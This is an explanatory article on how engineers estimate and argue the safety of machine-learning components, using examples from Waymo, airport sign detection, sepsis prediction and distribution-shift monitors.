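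Waymo's fleet is much larger than that. The company reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to the end of September 2025, which is more than enough for statistics on injuries. It also reported that its rate of crashes with serious or worse injuries was about 90% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas.

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. By then, two people had died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo car, although neither car appears to have caused the crash. Human drivers at the national rate, which also counts deaths regardless of fault, would have been involved in about 1.4 deaths over the same distance. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion. Waymo was adding about 31 million miles a quarter in the summer of 2025, which would take it past 275 million by the end of 2026 even without the growth in its fleet since then. But 275 million miles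 is enough only if there are no deaths, and with two the requirement is about 580 million.

City streets also differ from the mix of roads behind the national figure. And Waymo's model changed over the course of these miles. If every software update counts as a new system, each version has a much shorter record. Engineers can combine the records only if they have reason to believe that updates do not make the cars more dangerous.

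### Starting from prior confidence

Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to combine test results with other evidence. They state how probable they consider each possible failure rate before the test, then update these probabilities using the results. But few engineers could justify a complete set of prior probabilities, and different choices can lead to very different conclusions.

Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and other reliability researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this burden. Engineers need to defend only one or two statements, such as being 90% confident that the failure probability is at most a certain value. The method then considers every set of prior probabilities that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For a test without failures, this works out as:

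```
confidence after n successes  ≥         θ × (1 − a)ⁿ
                                 ─────────────────────────────────
                                 θ × (1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − θ) × (1 − b)ⁿ

θ = prior confidence that the failure probability is at most a
b = the limit that the component must meet
```

In the least favourable case, a good component is no better than the engineers believe, and a bad one is only just over the limit, which makes it hardest to expose by testing. For the airport component, the limit b is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose the engineers have some confidence that the component is ten times better than this, so a is 2 × 10⁻⁵. The number of failure-free approaches they need for 95% confidence depends heavily on how confident they are at the start.

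| Prior confidence | Approaches without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4,200 |
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 10% | 28,600 |

At 90% the engineers need less than a third of the 15,000 approaches in the ordinary calculation. At 50% they need no fewer, but the answer is more useful because the 95% is now the probability that the component meets its limit.

In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed bootstrapping, which extends this reasoning to systems already in service. An operator begins with a period of use short enough that even modest confidence keeps the risk acceptable, and each period without a failure justifies a longer one. If engineers are initially 90% confident that a program is perfect, then after any number of successful runs, the chance that it will complete the same number again without a failure is at least 97%,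 even under the least favourable assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini's figure, which assumed no prior knowledge, was one half.

Engineers cannot have this guarantee for a learnt model, because they know the model is imperfect. They can at most be confident that failures are very rare, and that confidence helps only for a limited time. A component that misses one sign in 50,000 has about a 10% chance of missing at least one of the next 5,000.

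Even confidence that failures are rare is hard to justify. Developers of conventional software can point to reviewed requirements, traceable code and the record of earlier programs built in the same way. A careful development process for a sign detector gives some reason to trust the data and the test, but no obvious reason to be 90% sure, before testing, that the component is ten times better than it needs to be. The record of an earlier version is weak evidence, since retraining can introduce new errors. Zhao and colleagues find it hard to gather the prior knowledge that Bayesian methods need for a learnt model, because the model has many possible inputs and is sensitive to small changes in them.

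### Building an estimate from small regions

Zhao and colleagues propose to get more evidence from each labelled image. Their method, which the same team published in final form in 2023 with Dong as first author, adds up the failure probability region by region:

```
failure probability = Σ (share of inputs that fall in the region)
                        × (chance of a wrong answer within the region)
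```

The analysts divide the input space into small regions of similar images. They use data collected in operation to estimate how often inputs fall in each region. They then test the model on many slight variations of an image from each region to find how often it gives a wrong answer. If a region receives 1 in 1,000 inputs and the model is wrong on 2% of the variations, the region adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimated total error rate.

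The method saves labelling because one label serves for all the variations. This works only if every image in the region has the same correct answer. Zhao and colleagues rely on earlier research, which found that the distance between images of different kinds of object in standard collections was several times larger than the changes researchers usually make to test a model's sensitivity.

A model is called robust if its answers stay stable under small changes to its input, but robustness alone does not make it reliable. A classifier that answered "dog" to every image would be perfectly robust and nearly always wrong. Analysts must therefore count how often the answer is correct as well as how often it stays the same.

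Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment. Pai calls the method bottom-up because it starts with a trained model. Engineers could use it to check whether that model meets a limit derived from the safety objective.

The estimate is only as accurate as its two inputs. The frequency of each region is hard to determine when an image contains millions of numbers, and any error in it carries over into the estimate. Small variations of a clear image of a sign also provide little evidence about the same sign in fog, which lies in a different region and needs its own data. Different kinds of object are not always separated, either. In the earlier hazy-day example, a distant sign and a red panel produced identical pixels, so no region around that image has a single correct answer.

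The method also treats successive inputs as independent and estimates the chance of a wrong answer on one image. It could help developers of the airport system use fewer labelled images to show that their network meets the limit of 0.124, but they would still need whole approaches to test the per-sign objective.

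## When does an average error rate hide danger?

An average miss rate can be the wrong number for a safety calculation even when the test set matches the conditions of use exactly, because it gives every miss the same weight. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian 10 metres ahead may kill them, but if the pedestrian is 150 metres ahead, the car usually has several more seconds to detect them.

In a hypothetical test, developers run two detectors on the same 1,000 pedestrians, 200 of whom are within the car's braking distance. A late detection of any of those 200 leaves no room to stop.

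| | Missed within braking distance (of 200) | Missed farther away (of 800) | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Detector B | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Both detectors have a recall of 90%. But A misses 2.5% of the nearby pedestrians and B misses 30% of them.

### Adding up the risk

To tell the two apart, engineers can divide use into situations and add up the risk from each:

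```
risk = Σ f(s) × e(s) × h(s) × c(s)      (sum over every situation s)

f(s) = how often the situation occurs
e(s) = probability that the model makes an error in it
h(s) = chance that the error leads to harm
c(s) = severity of that harm
```

The first two factors alone give the error rate, as in the sum over small regions that Zhao and colleagues use, and all four together give a risk.

Suppose that one in 10 misses within braking distance leads to a collision, compared with one in 1,000 more distant misses, and that all collisions are equally severe. Detector A then causes about 0.6 collisions per 1,000 pedestrians and detector B about 6. An engineer who knew only the average miss rate would multiply it by the average chance that a miss leads to a collision, which is 2.08% over all 1,000 pedestrians. The resulting estimate is about 2 collisions for either detector, which is more than three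 times the true number for A and a third of the true number for B.

The difference is the covariance between the two quantities, which measures whether errors are more common where they do more harm:

```
average of (e × h) = (average of e) × (average of h) + covariance of e and h
```

An average error rate hides danger when the model is more likely to make mistakes in situations where they would do more harm. Fog, for example, can make a pedestrian harder to detect and also leave less time to react. The average is good enough if the covariance between the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do is zero, and it overstates the risk if the covariance is negative.

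Pai's method for the airport sign detector avoids part of this problem. The fault tree counts only errors that can lead to a missing alert, and the limits on the network apply to the 19 metres in which it has to recognise the sign. But the resulting objective, a failure probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, is still an average over all weather, light and airports. If the sun is low on 1% of approaches, and the component fails on 2% of those and on no others, its average failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, but a pilot taxiing into a low sun has a 1 in 50 chance of getting no alert, which is 100 times the average.

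Aviation rules accept some of this, since the FAA also states its limits as average probabilities. Engineers who want more protection can set a separate limit for each situation, but every situation held to the same limit would then need the 15,000 failure-free approaches calculated earlier.

### A separate estimate for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a way to keep such estimates. They trained YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images labelled with weather and time of day. They then counted how many of the people in the 10,000 validation images the detector found.

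| Situation | People found | People missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

The pooled recall is almost the same as the recall on clear days and barely reflects how the detector performs in fog. If the detector had found all 22 people in the fog, pooled recall would have risen only from 65.3% to 65.4%.

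For each situation, the method records how much evidence there is as well as what it suggests. It uses subjective logic, a form of probability calculation that splits each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

```
belief      = found  / (found + missed + 2)
disbelief   = missed / (found + missed + 2)
uncertainty = 2      / (found + missed + 2)

estimated recall = belief + uncertainty / 2
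```

The 2 acts like one imaginary detection and one imaginary miss. A situation with no data therefore has an uncertainty of 1 and an estimated recall of 50%. For fog at dawn or dusk, the belief is 5/24, the disbelief 17/24 and the uncertainty 2/24, so the estimated recall is 25%. On clear days the uncertainty is only 0.0005.

Developers can keep updating these estimates with data from the road, for example by running the detector in shadow mode, where it processes real camera images but does not control the vehicle. The vehicle's situation may be uncertain, so the method divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the vehicle assigns rain a probability of 80%, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a miss to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

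The method also combines the situations into one overall estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. For people, this estimate was the same as the pooled recall, but its uncertainty was about 21 times larger. The pooled calculation assumes a single fixed probability for all 24,650 people, so its uncertainty doesn't reflect how little is known about the rare situations. The separate estimates are more useful than the combined one because developers can use them to decide where to work. Herd and colleagues suggest improving the model where recall is clearly too low, and testing more where recall looks adequate but the uncertainty is high. They put fog at dawn or dusk in the group that needs more testing, although its recall looks far from adequate.

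In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 trials. The simulation satisfied all the method's assumptions, so it tests whether the calculation is correct more than whether the method is useful.

### The limits of small samples

A sample of 22 people is enough to suggest that the detector does worse in fog, but too small to show how much worse. If the 22 results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 8% to 45%. The results may not be independent if several of the people appear in the same image.

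The problem is worse for trucks on foggy nights. The validation images contained only one such truck, and the detector missed it. The method gives an estimated recall of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. This estimate is more sensible than concluding that the detector never finds such trucks, but most of the 33% comes from the imaginary observations. A safety case could not use the 33%, but it could use the high uncertainty as a reason to restrict operation or collect data.

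Defining situations in more detail makes the samples smaller still. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or darkness, produce 1,024 combinations. Even if the 24,650 people were spread evenly, each combination would contain only about 24. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy, but have not tried it. Using too few conditions can hide failures that cluster within a situation. For example, a detector might find most people at night but miss those in dark clothes.

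Mislabelling the conditions can also distort an estimate. When the researchers deliberately counted some clear-day results as fog results, the estimate for fog rose visibly even with a small share of wrong labels, because there was little real fog data to outweigh them.

Testers can reduce the shortage by looking for difficult cases. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow the idea from conventional software testing that a good test is one likely to expose a defect. They start with an ordinary test set, look for missing combinations of conditions, add images to fill the gaps and check whether measured performance falls, as it did for both of their examples, a stop-sign recogniser and a network that finds railway tracks. The fall is weak evidence that the added images were realistic or important, because the process selects images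 partly for their ability to lower the score.

A test set with extra difficult cases no longer matches the operational profile. Suppose testers added 2,000 people in fog to the BDD100K images and the detector found a quarter of them. Its pooled recall would drop from 65.3% to 62.3%, even though neither the detector nor the weather had changed. Testers can avoid this distortion by using the extra images only to estimate recall in fog more precisely, and then weighting that estimate by how often fog occurs in use.

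None of this distinguishes detector A from detector B in the first example. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian the same as missing a distant, mostly hidden one. The method estimates the first two factors in the risk sum but leaves out the chance and severity of harm.

### Metrics that weight errors by danger

Researchers have proposed several ways to include those factors when they score a detector. The simplest uses distance, so testers can count only objects within a certain range or give more weight to closer objects. The right range depends on speed, because a car's braking distance roughly quadruples when its speed doubles.

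Time to collision takes speed into account by dividing the distance to an object by the speed at which the gap is closing. A pedestrian 20 metres ahead of a car moving at 5 metres per second is 4 seconds away. An oncoming vehicle 60 metres away, with the gap closing at 30 metres per second, is 2 seconds away, so it gets more weight even though it is three times as far away. But the measure can give too little weight to a child standing at the kerb, who is not on a collision course until they step into the road.

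A third approach measures how much an error changes what the vehicle would do. Testers run the driving software's planner twice, once with the true positions of all objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the routes. Missing a parked car in a side street hardly changes the plan, but missing a pedestrian on a crossing may produce a route straight through them. Philion, Kar and Fidler introduced a metric of this kind in 2020. They picked scenes in which the new metric and standard metrics ranked errors differently, and human judges agreed with the new metric 79% of the time. However, the score also depends on the planner, so missed cyclists will look harmless if the planner gives too little weight to cyclists.

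Safety-weighted metrics can change which model looks best. In *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2023), Ceccarelli and Montecchi weighted objects by their distance, direction and relative speed, and used the weights to compare detectors on the public nuScenes driving data. In several settings, the detectors that ranked highest on the standard nuScenes score were not the best on the safety-weighted one. A developer who chose by the standard score could therefore have picked a less safe detector, at least by this measure.

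The weights are judgements, and few of them are based on evidence about how often an error causes a crash. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) found no industry consensus on how to evaluate a learnt function's performance for safety-critical use.

A weighted score is also not a probability, so a score of 0.8 cannot be used in a fault tree. Engineers who start from a safety objective need the rates of specific errors, such as the share of pedestrians within braking distance that the detector misses. For detector B, that share is 30%, which they can compare directly with the rate the objective allows. Weighted scores are more useful earlier, when developers are choosing between models.

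### Is expected loss the wrong measure of safety?

Kush Varshney, a machine-learning researcher at IBM, made a more general objection to averages in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). Varshney argues that safety means reducing both the risk of serious harms and the uncertainty about them, and that a low average loss, and so a low generalisation error, does not ensure either.

An average error rate can hide danger because standard loss functions, such as zero-one loss, do not measure harm to people. Rare inputs also affect the average so little that training may leave the model's behaviour on them almost to chance. Finally, averages describe what happens over a very large number of uses, which offers little reassurance to a person whom the system affects only once.

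Much of this objection applies to a badly chosen average. Engineers can choose a loss that counts only errors that contribute to a particular failure condition, as Pai does. They can also calculate the average separately for fog, low sun or children near a road, which addresses part of the concern about individuals. The pilot who taxis into a low sun would then have an error limit for those conditions.

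An average that combines different harms can mislead even when the losses are carefully chosen. If developers gave a death a loss of 10,000 and a needless hard stop a loss of 1, a model that caused one more death and 20,000 fewer hard stops would count as an improvement. Aviation avoids this trade by setting a separate limit for each failure condition, so making minor failures rarer does not allow more catastrophic ones. Each limit is still on an expected loss, but one that counts only one kind of failure.

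Varshney's point about uncertainty is harder to answer, because no choice of loss function provides evidence about situations with hardly any data. A single example of a truck on a foggy night is compatible with almost any miss probability. Engineers can at least use the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the measured rate, so that the estimate is more cautious when data is scarce. But for rare and severe harms this upper end will often be too high to meet the objective, so the safety argument will need other evidence.

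### Robotaxis and school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have had very good average results but also a specific failure that kept recurring. Waymo says that up to June 2026 they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

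During part of the same period, the cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In Texas and other states, drivers must wait while such a bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating in October 2025 after an incident in Georgia. NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

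Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. Moving out of the way of a bus is usually right, but here it was dangerous. All 3,067 cars with the software had this systematic fault.

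Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The cars drove nearly all those miles with no stopped school bus in sight, so this low rate is less relevant than the share of stopped school buses they passed illegally, which the recall report does not give. None of the incidents caused a collision, so they do not appear in the crash statistics.

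In the risk sum, the situation was rare and one error was unlikely to cause harm, but the harm could have been a child's death. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases, according to The Robot Report. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and announced a recall in December. It considered the fix sufficient. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The Austin district said that five of its 19 cases happened after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem.

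At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, so human drivers are a poor standard in this situation. The recall report also does not say whether the prediction method behind the earlier incidents was learnt. The case is therefore evidence about averages for a whole driving system, and only indirectly about the error rate of a learnt model.

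In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the company said the update was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) records Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, so monthly citation counts would need to be adjusted for how many school buses the cars met.

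## What happens when operation differs from the test data?

A distribution shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its test, or occur more or less often. Conditions may change after the test, for example when an airport replaces its signs. They may also have differed from the start, because the testers filmed where it was convenient.

The most familiar kind of difference is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to each one stays the same. Suppose developers test a sign detector between April and October, and in January it has to detect "No Entry" signs half covered in snow. The signs still mean the same thing, but the network may not recognise them.

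In a label shift, some correct answers become more or less common. For example, a hospital model might raise an alert for 60% of the patients who develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and for 10% of those who don't. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, the model raises 42 correct alerts and 93 false ones per 1,000 patients. In a hospital where only 2% develop it, the model raises 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones. The model misses 40% of sepsis cases in both hospitals, but the share of alerts that are correct is 31% in the first and only 11% in the second, where staff may start to ignore the alerts.

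In a concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. A model might recommend an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and test results. If the local bacteria become resistant to that drug, the patient records look the same as before, but following the model's advice can now leave an infection untreated.

### How far the error rate can move

If the right answer to each input has not changed, engineers can put an upper limit on the effect of a shift. A fixed model gets the same inputs wrong before and after, and only the frequencies of those inputs differ:

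```
error rate in use − error rate in testing = Σ wrong(x) × (Q(x) − P(x))

P(x) = how often x occurs in the population that the testers sampled
Q(x) = how often x occurs in use
```

The error rate rises most if the model is wrong on every input that has become more frequent and right on all the others. Even then, it cannot rise by more than all the increases in frequency added together. Both sets of frequencies add up to 1, so the increases and decreases have the same total, which is half the sum of all the changes:

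```
| change in error rate |  ≤  ½ × Σ | Q(x) − P(x) |
```

Statisticians call the right-hand side the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common.

At the two imaginary airports in the earlier table, the share of signs in ordinary daylight differed by 10 percentage points, and the other two categories made up the difference. If the images within each category are alike at both airports, the distance between the airports' image distributions is 0.1, so no detector's error rate could differ between them by more than 10 percentage points. The error rate of the detector in the example differed by 4.8 points.

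For the airport braking system, the network has a target miss probability of 0.1 and a limit of 0.124, which Pai derived from the safety objective. A network that just meets the target is certain to stay within the limit only if the distance between testing and use is at most 0.024. Beyond that, the result depends on how well the network copes with the new conditions. Suppose it misses half the signs in snow, and snow affects 6% of the images:

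```
0.94 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.124
```

The network has now reached its limit, although 94% of its work is the same as before.

The effect on the pilot is much worse, because the snow lasts for the whole approach to a sign. With a miss probability of 0.5, the component fails to confirm about 39% of snowy signs, even if the misses on successive images are independent. If 6% of signs are snowy, it fails at about 2.3% of all signs, which is more than 100 times the permitted rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. It would stay within that rate only if no more than about 1 sign in 2,600 were snowy.

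Engineers cannot measure the total variation distance between two sets of camera images directly. Two films of the same taxiway on the same afternoon will almost never contain an identical frame, so comparing exact images gives a distance of 1. They can instead sort the images by weather, time of day and similar conditions, and compare the share of images in each category. But sorting can lower the distance and cannot raise it, so a perfect match on weather and time of day does not prove that the images match.

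### What happened when researchers repeated a test

Even a careful attempt to reproduce a test set can introduce a substantial shift. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two public collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They took the new images from the original sources and followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling them. For ImageNet, they also used only photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals.

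Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy and were left with one, a difference between the two sets of images. Chance could account for only about one percentage point, because the new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images. If years of tuning models on the same test images had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most, but the better models tended to lose less. The researchers could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by choosing only the easiest of the new candidate images, so small decisions about which photographs to keep had a large effect.

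If the whole fall came from such differences, the bound implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.1 between two test sets built by the same written procedure. That is four times the distance that would guarantee that the sign detector meets its limit. However, a sign detector's performance would not necessarily fall by 11 points, because the models tested are now old and sorting photographs into a thousand categories is harder than finding one type of sign.

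### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Hospitals provide evidence from actual use. Epic, a supplier of hospital record software, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

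Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, and published the results in 2021. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without, which would be 50% for guessing. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* compares their result of 63% with the 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet. With alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

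The two evaluations differed in how they defined sepsis as well as in their patients, so the change of patients does not explain the whole gap. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from IHPI, a health policy institute at the university, reports that one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used a definition that it considered more meaningful to doctors.

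Results from later evaluations of the same model ranged from 47% to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, using scores it produced in real time after each system installed it. For a fair comparison, they found the score at which the model would detect 60% of sepsis cases at each health system.

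| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Correct rankings | Score needed to detect 60% | False alerts among patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 82% | 14 | 17% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 85% | 29 | 12% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 90% | 37 | 6% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 92% | 35 | 4% |

The new version was better than the old one everywhere, but a hospital could not safely copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases. The differences are too large to be explained by a label shift alone, which would leave the false alert rate the same at any given score. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital, which was more common at Emory and MetroHealth. But each health system had fine-tuned the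 model on its own past patients, so the table compares four slightly different models as well as four populations.

Some patients were outside the range in which the model works. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Counting them as misses would raise the miss rate considerably.

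Using a model can also cause a shift. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after installation, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely, but they could not rule it out.

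### Arguing that the data match the conditions of use

Developers who want to show in advance that their data are good enough usually start from the operational design domain. They collect data for each part of it, then check that the data are complete, meaning they cover the whole domain, and representative, meaning each condition appears about as often as it will in use.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) did such a check on LARD, a public set of images for training networks to find runways during landing. Their domain limited the aircraft's position and angle, for example to within three nautical miles of the runway, and required clear daylight. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) met the limits on position and angle, and the researchers discarded the rest. They could not check the weather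 in the same way because the dataset did not record it.

EASA's MLEAP project, which also tried out the generalisation bounds described earlier, spent two years looking for better ways to check data. As Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, explain, the team identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and reviewed over 80 references. It tried selected methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks:

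- transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong
- finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy
- avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft, where a network replaces lookup tables.

The team found many of the methods useful but none sufficient. No tool measured completeness or representativeness directly, or separated even a few of the factors from one another, so experts had to interpret every result. Methods for classification were reasonably well developed, but those for transcription were much less so, and the team's experiments on numerical representations of speech gave no helpful results.

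Two of the problems Galibert and colleagues report are more fundamental. To judge objectively whether data are representative, engineers need to know the true distribution of inputs in use, which is what they are trying to establish. Completeness also conflicts with representativeness, because the model needs extra examples of rare cases to learn them. Weighting the results, as with the extra fog images discussed earlier, reduces this conflict for test data, but developers still have to find out how often each condition occurs.

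An argument from the domain also depends on someone having thought of the right parameters. If the developers of a sign detector list weather, light, distance and angle, they can collect a dataset balanced across all four and still have no images of a sign behind a construction fence.

### Detecting a shift during use

The argument made in advance may be wrong, so engineers can also have software check for a shift while the system is running. SafeML, a well-known method, compares the distribution of new inputs with that of the training data. *Q-SafeML* (2025) describes how SafeML uses this comparison to estimate a possible loss of accuracy and to call for human intervention.

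Suppose the software compares images by brightness. For each brightness level, it calculates the share of training pixels at or below that level, which gives a curve rising from 0 to 1. It does the same for the new pixels and measures the distance between the two curves. One such measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the area between them. The software then repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data to estimate how often a distance this large would arise by chance. If such distances are rare enough, it reports a shift.

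In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) used such a check to update a risk estimate during a journey. They simulated a platoon, in which driverless vehicles closely follow a leading vehicle, and used a network to read speed-limit signs. The check measures the distance between the red, green and blue values in each image of a sign and those in the training images for the sign type the network reports. It marks the reading as unreliable if, for any colour, a distance that large has a probability of 1% or less.

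The result goes into a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each link. Other variables include the vehicle's speed, its distance from the one ahead and the quality of its sensors. From these, the software calculates the probabilities of six states, ranging from fully safe to a critical failure of the sign reader. With the speed and distance within limits, a warning from the check changed the estimates as follows:

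| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fully safe | 42% | 2% |
| Critical failure of the sign reader | 4% | 54% |

The vehicle would then stop relying on the sign reader and fall back to a simpler way of keeping its distance. Without the check, if the network misread the sign in a 30 zone as a higher limit, the software could rate a vehicle driving at 60 as most probably safe.

The evidence that the check works is limited. Arshadizadeh and colleagues present only ten cases with the check, and in two of them it raised a false alarm about a correct reading. They also acknowledge that it occasionally misses errors. They concentrated on images that the network had misread, so the results do not show how often the check would reject correct readings in ordinary driving. It might do so often, because one photograph usually has a much narrower range of colours than a whole collection. The 54%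 also depends on the accuracy of the probabilities in the tables, which the study does not support with failure data from real vehicles.

### Where shift detectors fail

Dario and colleagues tested a similar kind of detector more thoroughly. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). It rejects the image if any of these is outside the range seen in nearly all the training images. They ran it on 2,212 artificial images of 79 runways that the network had not seen, and on the same images with added fog, blur or noise. They counted the network as wrong if it missed the runway, placed it inaccurately or reported one that was not there.

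| Images | Network wrong | Network wrong, image accepted | Network right, image rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
| Moderate frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% |

The detector missed about 85% of the errors in moderately blurred images. It caught every error in the noisy images, but only because it rejected all of those images. In heavy fog, it rejected 95% of the images, although the network was still right on 71%.

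The researchers also combined it with two other monitors, one that checked the aircraft's position and angle against the domain and one that looked for unusual activity inside the network. On the original images, the three together cut the share of undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5%, but needlessly rejected 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors currently reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

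These failures arise partly because a network may cope well with an unfamiliar image and fail on a familiar one. Because many shifts do no harm, *Monitor and Recover* (2025) recommends monitoring safety itself, for example by predicting whether a vehicle is about to hit something.

A detector that checks one image at a time will also miss some shifts. A sign with the sun behind it is normal at both imaginary airports, and only a count over many images would show that such signs are five times as common at airport B. No comparison of inputs, however large, can reveal a pure concept shift. When bacteria become resistant, for example, the patient records stay the same, and doctors notice only when the treatment stops working.

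Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee that holds despite a shift, but they require a known limit on the size of the shift. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) discusses one that works only while the inputs stay within a set statistical distance of the data used to calibrate it. This method needs more calibration data as that distance grows. The paper's own method allows any shift but gives a slightly weaker guarantee.

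### Counting disturbed inputs as ordinary errors

Engineers usually test a model's robustness to disturbed or abnormal inputs separately from its generalisation. Pai proposes to treat both as parts of one generalisation error:

```
generalisation error = errors due to a lack of robustness + all other errors
```

Pai reasons that a model usually fails on abnormal inputs because its developers described the domain too narrowly. Aviation practice already treats a lack of robustness in conventional software the same way, as a flaw in the requirements.

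For example, raindrops on the lens might affect 2% of the images of signs, and the network might miss the sign in half of those. Raindrops then contribute 0.01 to the miss probability, which leaves 0.114 of the permitted 0.124 for all other causes. This is better than a separate robustness score because engineers can trace the effect of raindrops to the safety objective and compare it with other causes of error.

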